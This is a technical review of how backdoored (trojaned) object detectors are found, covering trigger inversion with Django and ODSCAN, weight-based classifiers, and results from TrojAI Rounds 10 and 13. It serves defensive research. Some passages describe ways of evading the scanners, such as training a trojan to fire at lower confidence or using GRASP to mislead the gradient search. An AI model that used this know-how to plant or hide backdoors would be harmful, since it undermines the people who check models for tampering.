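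Suppose an attacker has trained a classifier to read any traffic sign with a yellow square of 4 by 4 pixels as a speed limit sign. The search should then find a patch of about 16 pixels that makes the classifier read every sign that way. The other classes have no such trigger, so their patches might need 80 or 100 pixels. Neural Cleanse compares the patch sizes for all classes and flags the model if one is unusually small.

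Most later methods build on this mask and pattern (Tao, 2022, *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*). Three of them have served as baselines for object detectors alongside Neural Cleanse. Tabor adds penalties for patches that are scattered across the image. Pixel, the method from Tao's paper, represents the pattern in a way that makes the search smoother. ABS looks for neurons that push the model towards one class and then searches for a patch that activates them.

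### Why detectors are harder

This kind of search can't get useful gradients from a detector's final output. Suppose a patch raises the confidence of a "kite" candidate box from 0.01 to 0.04. That is still below the 0.05 filter threshold, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. At 0.05, the kite suddenly appears. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) causes similar jumps. Scanners for detectors therefore work on the candidate boxes before filtering, because their confidences change smoothly.

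The search is also much larger. The program doesn't know the target class, where to put the patch or which box the trigger affects. Cheng and colleagues put the number of combinations at N × B × B, for N classes and B possible boxes. For a detector with 80 classes and images of 300 by 300 pixels, which have room for about two billion boxes, that is

80 × (2 × 10⁹)² ≈ 3 × 10²⁰

They reduce this number in stages. SSD's 8,732 candidates cover the image well enough to replace the two billion possible target boxes, which leaves about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ combinations. Triggers usually work close to the object, so the program only needs to try positions around it. During the search, some candidates respond to the patch more than others, so the program can concentrate on those instead of trying each one separately. It still has to choose the classes.

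Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger works on every class, so it needs one search per target class. A TrojAI trigger usually acts on one source class, which means one search for each ordered pair of classes. The number of pairs accounts for much of the time that the older scanners need. The hours below are Cheng and colleagues' averages for Neural Cleanse on SSD models, and the last column follows from them:

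| Images | Classes | Pairs | Hours per model | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | 18 | 306 | 2.2 | 26 |
| Synthetic signs | 32 | 992 | 8.2 | 30 |
| COCO | 80 | 6,320 | 119.7 | 68 |

The 50 hours per model reported for older scanners is an average over seven groups like these. Neural Cleanse was slowest on the Faster R-CNN group for COCO, at 167 hours. Tabor and Pixel were about as slow as Neural Cleanse overall. ABS averaged only about eight minutes because it follows up a few suspicious neurons instead of every pair, so Reese and colleagues are probably wrong to list it among the 50-hour scanners.

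### Django's unequal weights

Shen and colleagues first tried the simplest adaptation of Neural Cleanse. They minimized the average of −ln q over all candidates whose intersection over union (IoU) with the object was at least 0.5. This failed in two ways. On a Faster R-CNN model with a suppressing trigger, the average loss fell below 0.1, as if the search had succeeded, but the patch didn't make any objects disappear. On a model with a relabelling trigger, the loss stayed above 10 and the success rate stayed low.

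To find out why, they put the real triggers on images and examined the candidates one by one. In a model with a relabelling trigger, the trigger affected only about 10 of the 84 candidates around the object (12%). In a model with a suppressing trigger, about 85% of the candidates already counted as background without the trigger, and the trigger changed only the other 15%.

Some invented numbers show how an average hides this. Suppose a relabelling trigger raises the target confidence of 10 candidates to almost 1 and leaves the other 74 at 10⁻¹⁰. Each of the 74 has a loss of 23.0, so

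average loss = 74 × 23.0 / 84 ≈ 20.3

Without the trigger the average would be 23.0. Even the attacker's own trigger would barely reduce it, and most of the gradient comes from boxes that will never change. For suppression, suppose that 85 of 100 candidates have a background confidence of almost 1 and the other 15 are at 0.5:

average loss = 15 × 0.69 / 100 ≈ 0.10

The loss looks excellent, although 15 candidates can still report the object.

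Django, Shen and colleagues' scanner, gives each candidate its own weight. For candidate i, with box bᵢ and target confidence qᵢ, the loss is

−IoU(bᵢ, bₛ) · φ(qᵢ^γ; μ, σ) · ln qᵢ

φ(z; μ, σ) = exp[−(z − μ)² / (2σ²)] / (σ√(2π))

Here bₛ is the source object's true box, γ is a constant of at least 1, and φ is the Gaussian (normal) bell curve, with its peak at μ and a width set by σ. A candidate therefore gets a large weight if it fits the object well and its target confidence is near μ.

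The search starts with μ = 0.1 and σ = 2. A curve that wide is almost flat between 0 and 1, so at first all confidences count about equally. The program then adjusts μ and σ together with the patch, and the curve becomes narrower and moves towards higher confidences. If it reached μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2, with γ = 1, the weights from φ would be:

| Target confidence | Weight relative to the peak |
|---|---|
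| 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 |

The search then concentrates on boxes partway to the target class, and gives little weight to those that are far from it or have already changed. This is roughly the reverse of focal loss, a common method for training detectors that gives the most weight to the boxes the model gets most wrong. The shape of the curve doesn't seem to matter much. With a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak, Django had an AUC of 0.90 on 20 models, compared with 0.95 with the Gaussian.

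Django also reduces the number of class pairs before it searches for a patch. A detector that labels patched pizzas "giraffe" tends to give ordinary pizzas a slightly higher giraffe score. Django therefore runs clean pictures of each class through the model and records the five highest-scoring classes for every candidate. It keeps a pair if the target class is among those five for at least half of the candidates. On average, this reduced the pairs from 6,320 to 93 for COCO, from 2,602 to 47 for synthetic signs and from 306 to 51 for DOTA. The true pair was still on the list for more than 88% of the trojaned models, and for the rest Django would have to find the trojan through another pair.

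### Django's results

Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 training models from the two rounds. They included only relabelling and suppressing triggers, and left out Round 10's Faster R-CNN models. The table gives the AUCs, with Django's preselection of pairs added to Neural Cleanse, Pixel and Tabor:

| Images | Detector | Clean / trojaned | ABS | Neural Cleanse | Pixel | Tabor | Django |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
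| Synthetic | SSD | 16 / 8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Synthetic | Faster R-CNN | 16 / 8 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Synthetic | DETR | 16 / 8 | n/a | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| DOTA | SSD | 8 / 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| DOTA | Faster R-CNN | 8 / 4 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| COCO | SSD | 36 / 36 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

(The group sizes assume that each total was split evenly between types of detector. ABS doesn't work on DETR.)

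Django performed best in every group. The COCO result is the most reliable because that group is the largest. Django's precision and recall on COCO correspond to finding 32 of 36 trojaned models with one false alarm. The DOTA groups are too small to support strong conclusions, and some of their baseline figures look wrong. For example, Neural Cleanse is reported to have found 12.5% of the trojaned SSD models trained on DOTA, which isn't possible with four models.

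Without the preselection, Neural Cleanse, Pixel and Tabor exceeded the one-hour limit that Shen and colleagues set, so their answers were based on whatever they had found by then. In a test of Django on four clean and four trojaned models of each type, removing the preselection reduced the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.63. Removing the Gaussian weights reduced it from 1.00 to 0.75 for SSD, and from 0.88 to 0.75 for Faster R-CNN and DETR. With so few models, one wrong yes-or-no answer changes the AUC by 0.125, so the benefit of the weights for Faster R-CNN and DETR could be due to a single model of each type.

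Shen and colleagues had equal numbers of suppressing and relabelling triggers but don't report results for each separately, so there could be a difference between them that the scores don't show. They report that these models average 0.80 mAP on clean images, which is another reason to doubt Cheng and colleagues' claim that the models in both rounds exceed 0.9.

Django was too slow for the competition's ten-minute limit in most groups. It took about 4 minutes per model for DETR but 11 to 35 minutes for the others. (Shen and colleagues give the Round 13 limit as 30 minutes, which the slowest group would also have missed.)

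### How ODSCAN searches

ODSCAN came from the same group at Purdue University a year later. It keeps Django's two main ideas, preselecting class pairs and weighting the boxes, but implements them differently. It also restricts the patch's shape and checks the detector's confidence in the result.

To choose the pairs, ODSCAN places random patches on or near objects of each class. It collects the candidates that overlap the object with an IoU of at least 0.5 and averages their confidence for every other class. It keeps the five pairs with the highest averages for the next step. This can work because a random patch may resemble the trigger enough to activate the trojan slightly. In a Round 10 model whose trojan makes it label horses as bears, for instance, "bear" had the second-highest average confidence on pictures of horses, after "horse".

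Cheng and colleagues chose the number five after checking how often the true pair made the list in 12 trojaned models for each effect:

| Pairs kept | Relabelling | Suppression | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 5 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 10 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

For each pair, ODSCAN then begins a warm-up, in which it adjusts the patch to minimize

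warm-up loss = Σ sᵢ · (−ln qᵢ)

The sum runs over all candidates. For an object of a real source class, sᵢ is 1 if candidate i overlaps the object with an IoU of at least 0.5, and −1 if it doesn't. The search therefore raises the target confidence of boxes on the object and lowers it elsewhere. For injection, the source class is "background", so the signs are reversed. The target class can also be "background", which covers suppression.

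After 20 passes, ODSCAN adds a weight and continues for another 10:

second loss = Σ sᵢ · qᵢ · (−ln qᵢ)

The only change is the factor qᵢ, the box's current target confidence, which gives more weight to boxes that have started to respond and very little to those that haven't. The program has to hold this weight fixed while it calculates each step. Minimizing the whole product −q ln q would lower the confidence of any box already below 1/e (about 0.37), because the product shrinks as q approaches 0.

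The effect of the weight is clearest in the gradient. In a detector whose class confidences add up to 1 (through the usual softmax function), a box pushes its own target score upwards with a strength of 1 − q during the warm-up and q(1 − q) afterwards:

| Target confidence q | Warm-up: 1 − q | Afterwards: q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.000001 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
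| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose an injection trigger could affect 10 of 8,700 background boxes, and those 10 have reached a confidence of 0.05 while the rest are at one in a million. The 10 boxes supply about 0.1% of the total push during the warm-up and about 98% with the weight. The weight also makes the push strongest in the middle of the confidence range, so it has much the same effect as Django's bell curve without any extra numbers to adjust.

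For suppression, the weight can make the search push a confident box less than a weaker duplicate, even though it has to remove both. If a box reports a bear with a confidence of 0.92, its background confidence is at most 0.08, so the push towards background is at most 0.07. A duplicate at 0.73 can get a push of up to 0.20. During the warm-up, the more confident box gets the larger push, which may be one reason for having both stages.

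### Polygons and the final decision

Many TrojAI triggers work only in a specific shape, but Neural Cleanse tends to produce scattered pixels. ODSCAN therefore confines the patch to a small square, by default 6% of the image's width, and uses four straight lines, one across each corner, to cut the square down to a polygon. Eight numbers set where the lines meet the square's sides, and the search adjusts these numbers along with the patch's colours.

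A line that simply deleted everything on one side of it would again have no useful gradient, so ODSCAN uses a gradual transition. Take the line that cuts off the corner at (0, 0) by passing through (a, 0) and (0, b). For a pixel at (u, v), the program calculates

h = b·u + a·v − a·b

mask value = ½ + ½ tanh(γh)

The value h is negative in the corner and positive on the other side of the line. Because tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, the mask value rises from 0 to 1, and γ (unrelated to Django's γ) determines how steeply. In a square with sides of length 1, with a = b = 0.5 and γ = 10, a pixel at (0.1, 0.1) has h = −0.15 and a mask value of 0.05, so it almost disappears. A pixel at (0.5, 0.5) has h = 0.25 and a mask value of 0.99, so it stays. ODSCAN multiplies the values for all four lines together, then multiplies the result by an ordinary mask like the one in Neural Cleanse, which allows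 more complicated shapes.

ODSCAN's detection rate depends on the size of the square. In a test with 12 trojaned models, it found 11 with a square 6% as wide as the image, 9 at 3%, 5 at 12% and 3 at 25%. Cheng and colleagues explain that most of the triggers are between 5% and 10% of the image's width. The default setting thus depends on knowledge of the benchmark, but a buyer wouldn't know how large an attacker's trigger is.

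ODSCAN finally calls the model trojaned if any reconstructed trigger passes two tests:

- The attack success rate (ASR) is at least 0.6.
- The average confidence for the target class is at least 0.8.

Cheng and colleagues removed the main parts of ODSCAN one at a time and ran it on 12 trojaned and 12 clean models with synthetic images:

| Version | Trojaned models found | False alarms | Seconds per model |
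|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 449 |
| No preselection of pairs | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 8,565 |
| Square instead of polygon | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 463 |
| No weighting of boxes | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 510 |
| No confidence test | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 444 |

Without the preselection, the scan takes 19 times as long and finds no more trojans. The polygon makes the largest difference to the number of trojans found. This fits the benchmark's design, because TrojAI's triggers are polygons and the evaluators trained many models to ignore other shapes.

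### Results on the two rounds

Cheng and colleagues compared ODSCAN with the four baselines on the public training models. The table gives the share of models that each scanner classified correctly:

| Images | Detector | Models | Neural Cleanse | Tabor | Pixel | ABS | ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | SSD | 32 | 59% | 56% | 56% | 72% | 84% |
| Synthetic | Faster R-CNN | 28 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 61% | 89% |
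| Synthetic | DETR | 31 | 61% | 58% | 55% | n/a | 100% |
| COCO | SSD | 72 | 54% | 57% | 54% | 56% | 94% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 72 | 57% | 67% | 51% | 61% | 100% |
| DOTA | SSD | 15 | 67% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 93% |
| DOTA | Faster R-CNN | 15 | 60% | 87% | 73% | 60% | 93% |
| All | | 265 | 58% | 62% | 56% | 61% | 95% |

The baselines did little better than a scanner that calls every model clean, which would be right 51% of the time, even though Cheng and colleagues gave each baseline the threshold that worked best on these same models. In the DOTA groups, one model changes accuracy by almost 7 percentage points. ODSCAN beat Tabor on Faster R-CNN in that dataset by one model, with 14 correct answers against 13.

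The baselines are adapted from methods for image classifiers, and small choices in adapting them can greatly change the results. On SSD models trained on COCO, ABS flagged 97% of the trojaned models in Shen and colleagues' tests but 14% in Cheng and colleagues'. It performed close to chance overall in both, so the difference comes mostly from the threshold for flagging a model. A baseline's poor score is therefore weak evidence against the original method.

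Neither paper compares Django and ODSCAN directly, but both report results on the same 72 SSD models from Round 10. Django's precision and recall imply that it classified 67 correctly, and ODSCAN classified 68 correctly. ODSCAN is faster than Django, averaging about seven minutes per model, and was tested on a wider range of effects. But it averaged 13 minutes on Faster R-CNN models with synthetic images, which would have exceeded the time limit if NIST's server was no faster than the machine used in the paper.

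ODSCAN found suppressing triggers about as often as relabelling ones, so the suppressing triggers weren't noticeably harder to reconstruct, even though they leave nothing in the output to examine.

On the hidden test models, ODSCAN ranked second in Round 10 (AUC 0.951 against 0.963) and first in Round 13 (0.926 against 0.763).

Accounts of what won Round 10 conflict. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the winner combined trigger inversion with a classifier trained on labelled models. Reese and colleagues state that it was a customized version of ODSCAN from the same group, and their results table lists Purdue with an AUC of 0.96 for the round. Reese and colleagues are probably right, because members of the Purdue group co-wrote their report.

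If the earlier best rival score, 0.963, came from a version of ODSCAN, then it and the later score, 0.763, belong to different methods. The fall would then not support Cheng and colleagues' argument that trained classifiers could not handle the greater variety of Round 13.

### Patches that fool clean detectors

A search that is good at finding triggers also finds accidental weaknesses in clean detectors. When ODSCAN ran on the training models, the patches it produced had an average ASR of about 0.42 on clean detectors and 0.85 on trojaned ones. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6 to separate the two groups, and they added the confidence test because some patches for clean detectors still reached 0.6 or 0.7.

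They illustrate the test with five patches from each group. The reconstructed triggers had an average target confidence above 0.95, and the patches for clean models averaged 0.8. Since 0.8 is also the threshold, some of the clean-model patches must have met or exceeded it, so the confidence test works only in combination with the ASR test. In the comparison above, it prevented three false alarms among 12 clean models and caused one missed trojan.

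Both thresholds come from the training models, so ODSCAN's accuracy on those models is partly a result of fitting. ODSCAN also scored high on the hidden models, so the thresholds worked on new models from the same rounds, but they may not suit detectors from elsewhere.

Five of ODSCAN's eight false alarms were on detectors trained on synthetic traffic signs, some of which look alike. That similarity can't fully explain the false alarms, because ODSCAN had none on the 16 clean DETR models trained on the same kind of images.

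An attacker could also evade the confidence test by training the trojan to produce the target class with lower confidence. Cheng and colleagues built such a detector, with an intended confidence of 0.8, and ODSCAN reconstructed a trigger that worked on every image with a confidence of 0.73. They count this as a success because the corresponding value for a clean model was 0.002. But with the usual threshold of 0.8, the scanner would have classified the detector as clean.

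Another way to recognize an accidental patch is to examine the model's neurons. Ex-Ray, a method for image classifiers by Reese and colleagues, first identifies the neurons that distinguish two classes. If swapping the activations of those neurons between pictures of the two classes also swaps the model's answers, the neurons represent the natural difference between the classes. Ex-Ray then checks which neurons a reconstructed patch relies on. If the patch relies on largely the same neurons, it exploits the natural difference and probably isn't a planted trigger. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS by 17% to 41%. These results are for classifiers, and ODSCAN doesn't include such a check.

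Cheng and colleagues argue that accidental patches are less dangerous in practice because an attack on a self-driving car may have to work continuously for some time. If a patch works in 60% of video frames and the frames are independent, it would work in ten frames in a row only 0.6% of the time. But successive frames are very similar, so a patch that works in one will often work in the next, and the real chance could be much higher.

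### Trojans that the search misses

Cheng and colleagues examined two Round 13 models that ODSCAN wrongly classified as clean. In one, which has an injection trigger, none of the random patches resembled the trigger closely enough, so the true target class didn't make the list of five pairs. The preselection normally tries 30 patches per class. When it tried 500, it found a patch similar to the trigger, and the target class stood out. A slower scan that tries more patches would therefore catch some of the trojans that ODSCAN misses.

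The other model has a trigger that moves the box around a traffic sign, but only if the patch covers the whole sign. With partial overlap, the trigger worked only 50% of the time, below the 60% threshold. Cheng and colleagues object that such a trojan isn't legitimate, because a trigger shouldn't hide the object it acts on. The benchmark includes it anyway. The model also doesn't fit their results table, in which ODSCAN found all 15 models with triggers that move a box. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a model with the same number as having an "object appearing" trojan, so they may have classified it differently in the table.

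Reese and colleagues warn that trigger inversion assumes a small trigger that always looks much the same. It can also work poorly if several triggers lead to the same target class, or if the trigger resembles ordinary content. An attacker can also hinder the search with a technique called GRASP, which changes how a trojaned model responds to inputs close to the trigger. Following the gradient then no longer leads to the trigger, but the trojan still works.

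ODSCAN adds assumptions, such as a trigger near the object and a specific pair of classes. Wang and colleagues tested it in 2026 on detectors with scene-wide trojans, which don't have such a pair, and it classified every model as clean.

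## Finding trojans from the weights, and why Round 13 was harder

Weight analysis looks for signs of a trojan in a model's weights, without searching for a trigger. It needs a collection of models already labeled clean or trojaned. A program turns each model into a list of features, and a classifier learns which features go with trojans. One such method ranked models as well as the best trigger inversion did in Round 10, but did no better than chance in Round 13.

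### Turning a model into features

A detector stores its weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers, typically one or two per layer. Reese and colleagues describe three common kinds of feature that teams calculated for each tensor:

- simple statistics, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation
- a histogram of the weights, for example with 100 bins
- singular values, which measure how strongly a layer amplifies its input in different directions

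*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trojaned models have larger weights, which might be expected because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. In image classifiers from TrojAI's Round 11, the average size of the weights was useless for detection because clean and trojaned models overlapped almost completely. But a classifier that received the size of every tensor separately labeled 64% of models correctly, so the sizes contained some information about trojans.

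If a trigger works on every class, the model has to assign a much wider range of inputs to the target class than to the others, so the target class's weights in the final layer tend to add up to an unusually large total. A team at the University of California San Diego looked for this outlier among the classes, without needing labeled models. The sign should be weaker in TrojAI's object detectors, where a trigger usually acts on one source class.

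Networks trained from different random weights can also be hard to compare weight by weight, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places and keep their connections, the model works exactly as before, but many weights are in different positions. Histograms avoid this problem because they ignore position. Huster and colleagues address it by sorting each tensor's weights from smallest to largest.

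### The linear method step by step

Huster and colleagues asked whether a weighted sum of a model's own weights is enough to separate clean models from trojaned ones. They train a separate classifier for each architecture, in five steps:

1. Subtract the weights of the public model from which the detectors were fine-tuned, so that only the changes remain.
2. Divide the changes in each tensor by their standard deviation.
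3. Train a trial classifier on each tensor alone, test it on held-out models, and keep the 25 tensors that do best.
4. Rate every weight in those tensors by |AUC − 0.5|, where the AUC shows how well that weight alone separates the two groups, and keep the best 1,000.
5. Fit a logistic regression to those 1,000 numbers.

The logistic regression gives the probability of a trojan as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

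where x is the list of 1,000 numbers, and w and b are the coefficients that the fit chooses.

An invented example shows why the first two steps work well together. Suppose one weight is 0.500 in the public model. Two of the four detectors below trained for longer, so all their weights changed twice as much as those of the other two.

| Detector | Weight | Change | Standard deviation of changes in the tensor | Normalized change |
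|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, short training | 0.510 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| Clean, long training | 0.520 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| Trojaned, short training | 0.514 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 1.4 |
| Trojaned, long training | 0.528 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 1.4 |

The raw weight ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.75, because the clean detector with long training has a higher raw weight than the trojaned one with short training. The normalized change ranks all four correctly, for an AUC of 1. Subtraction alone would leave the ranking unchanged, since it lowers every value by the same 0.500.

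The fourth step can easily pick weights that separate trojaned from clean models only by chance. Round 13 has 47 SSD models for training, 23 trojaned and 24 clean, and each has about 35 million weights. With so few models, thousands of weights would have an AUC above 0.8 or below 0.2 even if none were related to trojans. Choosing tensors by their results on held-out models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

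### Results in the two rounds

Huster and colleagues submitted seven versions of their method, with and without subtraction, normalization, tensor selection and sorting. SRI International's team tried three other approaches, each with a neural network designed to ignore arbitrary orderings, such as the order of the layers:

- **Weight histograms** describe the weights and singular values of each layer.
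- **Gradient histograms** describe how a small change to each weight would affect the model's output on images with trial triggers.
- **Class-confusion statistics** record how often the detector reports an object of one class as another when a trial trigger is present.

Class confusion measures what the detector does, so it isn't really weight analysis. If a pattern makes the detector label most bears as kites but doesn't affect zebras, the bear-to-kite entry stands out whatever the weights look like.

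| Method | Round 10 AUC | Round 13 AUC | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear method, main version | 0.96 | 0.52 | Hidden test models |
| Linear method, all seven versions | 0.90–0.96 | 0.51–0.56 | Hidden test models |
| Weight histograms | 0.88 | – | Hidden test models |
| Gradient histograms | – | 0.51 | Hidden test models |
| Class confusion | – | 0.76 | Hidden test models |
| Weight statistics | – | 0.75 | Not stated |

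With 185 models, a scanner that guesses has a standard error of about 0.043, so even 0.56 is compatible with chance.

The class-confusion entry was probably the runner-up to ODSCAN in Round 13, since its AUC of 0.76 and cross-entropy of 0.59 match the runner-up's 0.763 and 0.585 when rounded. If so, the second-best scanner in that round also relied on the detector's behaviour.

It is less clear which models produced the 0.75 for weight statistics, from a team at the International Computer Science Institute. Cheng and colleagues give 0.694 as the best weight-analysis result on the Round 13 leaderboard, so the 0.75 came from a later submission or from other models. The team's total running time of 123,545 seconds would be 11 minutes per model for 185 models, which is over the server's ten-minute limit. But 0.694 is still well above chance, so Round 13's trojans do leave some trace in the weights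 that the linear method didn't find.

Reese and colleagues suggest that the gradient method failed because the trial triggers may not have activated any trojans, or because the many kinds of trigger left inconsistent signs. The class-confusion method did find a signal, so if it used the same trial triggers, the first explanation can't fully account for the failure.

### MNTD and ULP

Cheng and colleagues tested two older scanners that also learn from labeled models, MNTD and ULP. In their original form, both feed a model a set of optimized inputs and classify its responses, so they don't read the weights directly. Cheng and colleagues used only the public training models, and split each group into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth in rotation.

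| Images | Detector | Models | MNTD | ULP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | SSD | 72 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 72 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic | SSD | 32 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Synthetic | Faster R-CNN | 28 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Synthetic | DETR | 31 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| DOTA | SSD | 15 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| DOTA | Faster R-CNN | 15 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Average | | | 0.73 | 0.61 |

MNTD's AUC averages 0.82 on the two Round 10 groups and 0.70 on the five from Round 13. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the synthetic scenes, which use thousands of different objects, while each model learns only a few. The results fit this explanation, but the synthetic groups also have fewer than half as many models as the COCO groups, which could also lower the AUC. The DOTA results are too imprecise to show which explanation is right, because an AUC of 0.81 on 15 models has a standard error of about 0.12.

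### Did Round 10 reward a shortcut?

Cheng and colleagues argue that Round 10 favoured classifiers trained on labeled models because it had only one collection of images, two architectures and two effects. All detectors of one architecture also started from the same public weights, so they differ mainly in what the evaluators' training added. A classifier could therefore learn how TrojAI makes trojans, which may not help it detect trojans made another way.

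Round 10's detectors did share their starting weights, but so did Round 13's, since NIST took pre-trained models from public libraries for both. A shared starting point therefore can't explain why the method succeeded in one round and failed in the other. It isn't essential for success either. Huster and colleagues' results for their main version cover six rounds:

| Round | Task | Starting weights | Architectures | Training models per architecture | AUC |
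|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | Public | 2 | 72 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | Public | 3 | 96 | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection | Public | 3 | 40 | 0.52 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | Random | 2 | 119 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | Public | 3 | 40 | 0.97 |
| 16 | Game-playing agents | Random | 2 | 111 | 0.89 |

(The numbers per architecture are averages.)

The method also worked on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, all of which started from random weights. Without sorting, the AUC on the challenge's four groups ranged from 0.44 to 1.00, and with sorting it was at least 0.87. In Round 10, the method still reached 0.90 without subtracting the public model. A version that used sorted weights, with neither subtraction nor normalization, reached 0.93.

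The idea that models differ mostly because of the trojan is more plausible for Round 10. PyTorch's pretrained SSD and Faster R-CNN detectors were trained on COCO. If the evaluators started from those, a clean Round 10 detector had little left to learn, and much of the change in a trojaned detector's weights could come from the trojan. Round 13's detectors had to learn new traffic signs or aerial views, which would change many weights with or without a trojan.

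Suppose a trojan increases a certain weight by 2 units on average, and ordinary training makes that weight vary between models with a standard deviation of 1. If the weight is normally distributed among both clean and trojaned models, a random trojaned model has a higher value than a random clean one 92% of the time. If the standard deviation rises to 3 because every model learns different signs, this falls to 68%, although the trojan's effect is the same size.

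The hardest thing to test is whether the classifier learned TrojAI's procedure or something general about trojans. The closest evidence comes from 400 small networks that Huster and colleagues trained to recognize pictures of clothing. They trained the scanner on networks with one kind of trigger, either a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested it on networks with the other. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, so the scanner hadn't just learned the signs of one trigger. But the same team trained all the networks, presumably with the same procedure, so the scanner could still have learned some side effect of that procedure.

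### What changed in Round 13

Several things changed between the rounds, and the object-detection results alone can't show which of them made Round 13 harder. The other rounds and some arithmetic make a few explanations less likely.

The additional architecture matters little in itself, because the linear method trains a separate classifier for each architecture. But it leaves fewer training models per classifier: 47 for SSD, 43 for Faster R-CNN and 31 for DETR. Huster and colleagues say their method generally needs about 50. However, the method reached an AUC of 0.97 in Round 15, which also had three architectures and almost the same number of training models (120, compared with 121 in Round 13). A small training set is therefore not enough to explain the fall to chance in Round 13, although it may have made other problems worse.

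Nor can the new effects account for the whole fall. About 26 of Round 13's 57 trojaned training models have relabelling or suppressing triggers, and the other 31 add or move a box. Suppose the test models had the same mix, and the linear method was as good as before on the old effects but could only guess on the new ones. Its AUC would have been

(26 × 0.96 + 31 × 0.50) / 57 ≈ 0.71

The actual result was 0.52, so the method must also have failed on the old effects. Mixing four effects in one training set could have contributed, if each changes the weights differently.

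The variety of images is a more likely explanation. One SSD classifier had to cover both traffic signs and aerial photographs, and the difference between those could easily be larger than the difference between clean and trojaned models. The variety may also have kept the method from using some useful layers. Huster and colleagues leave out any tensor whose size differs between models, which usually means the final layers if the number of classes varies. Round 13's detectors don't all have the same number of classes, so the classifier probably couldn't use the layers that assign classes.

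Huster and colleagues' own explanation is that Round 13's training and test models have different distributions and triggers. NIST describes a single design for all the splits and doesn't mention such a difference, but the cross-entropy gives the idea some support. Huster and colleagues chose how strongly to penalize large coefficients by trying many settings and keeping the one with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out training models. A very strong penalty makes the classifier answer close to 0.5 every time, for a cross-entropy of about 0.69, so the chosen setting must have scored about 0.69 or lower on those models. On the hidden models, the main version scored 1.14, so it was often confident and wrong.

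That would happen if the hidden models were different, or if the program had chosen the 1,000 weights before it set some models aside, because weights that matched the trojan labels by chance would then do well on the held-out models too. Huster and colleagues don't specify the order. ODSCAN did about equally well on the training and test models, so any difference between them didn't affect trigger inversion much.

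### Spare capacity

NIST designed Round 13 partly to test whether spare capacity makes trojans harder to detect. According to Reese and colleagues, when a hard task already uses the whole network, a trojan disturbs important weights. When the task is easy, the trojan can spread over spare weights, where its effects look like ordinary variation.

Results from other models provide some evidence for this. The International Computer Science Institute's team kept the data and trigger the same and found that detection got worse as the models got larger. Reese and colleagues caution that larger models also produce more features, so the classifier needs more training examples. In Round 9, which was on text, Huster and colleagues had only about 23 training models for each classifier. When they added the released test models and evaluated on the holdout models, the average AUC was 0.77. On the hardest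 task, question answering, they did better on two smaller language models than on a larger one.

The final report's study of capacity, "Intersection of AI Model Capacity and Trojan Detection Accuracy", is less helpful than its title suggests. One part uses tiny networks, with six hidden layers of eight neurons each, that learn to separate dots of two colours. For each layer, the researchers recorded which combinations of neurons were active and calculated how far this was from using all combinations equally. A large difference means a lot of unused capacity. They then compared networks trained with and without a trojan.

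For two trojans in an easy pattern of dots, the measure changed by at least 0.45 for one colour and 0.70 for the other. For a trojan in a spiral, which is much harder to learn, the reported changes were only about 0.03. Under the simple capacity argument, the harder task should have made the trojan more visible, but the comparison doesn't isolate capacity because the spiral trojan also affected both colours and more regions. Retraining a network alone could change the measure by about 0.46, so even a change of 0.45 is hard to distinguish from noise.

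The other part examines four image classifiers from Round 4, one clean and three trojaned. Some layers in the trojaned models showed levels of use that didn't occur in the clean one. With only one clean model, there is no way to tell how unusual that is. The study also doesn't vary the amount of spare capacity.

Two results count against spare capacity as the main cause of Round 13's difficulty. MNTD did better on COCO's Faster R-CNN models (0.91) than on its SSD models (0.73), although Faster R-CNN has more weights and both types learned the same images. This is weak evidence because the two types differ in other ways. The stronger evidence is from Round 11, where the linear method reached 0.99 with 96 training models per architecture. That round's dataset is listed as Cityscapes, which suggests the same kind of artificial traffic-sign scenes as in Round 13. Its networks should have had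 plenty of spare capacity for such scenes. Spare capacity may still matter more for detectors or when there are fewer training models, but it doesn't always hide a trojan from weight analysis.

### The case for reading the weights

Even if weight analysis depends on models sharing a starting point, it could still be useful in practice, because a real attacker could also fine-tune a public detector. The defender could then download the same detector and train a scanner on their own clean and trojaned versions of it.

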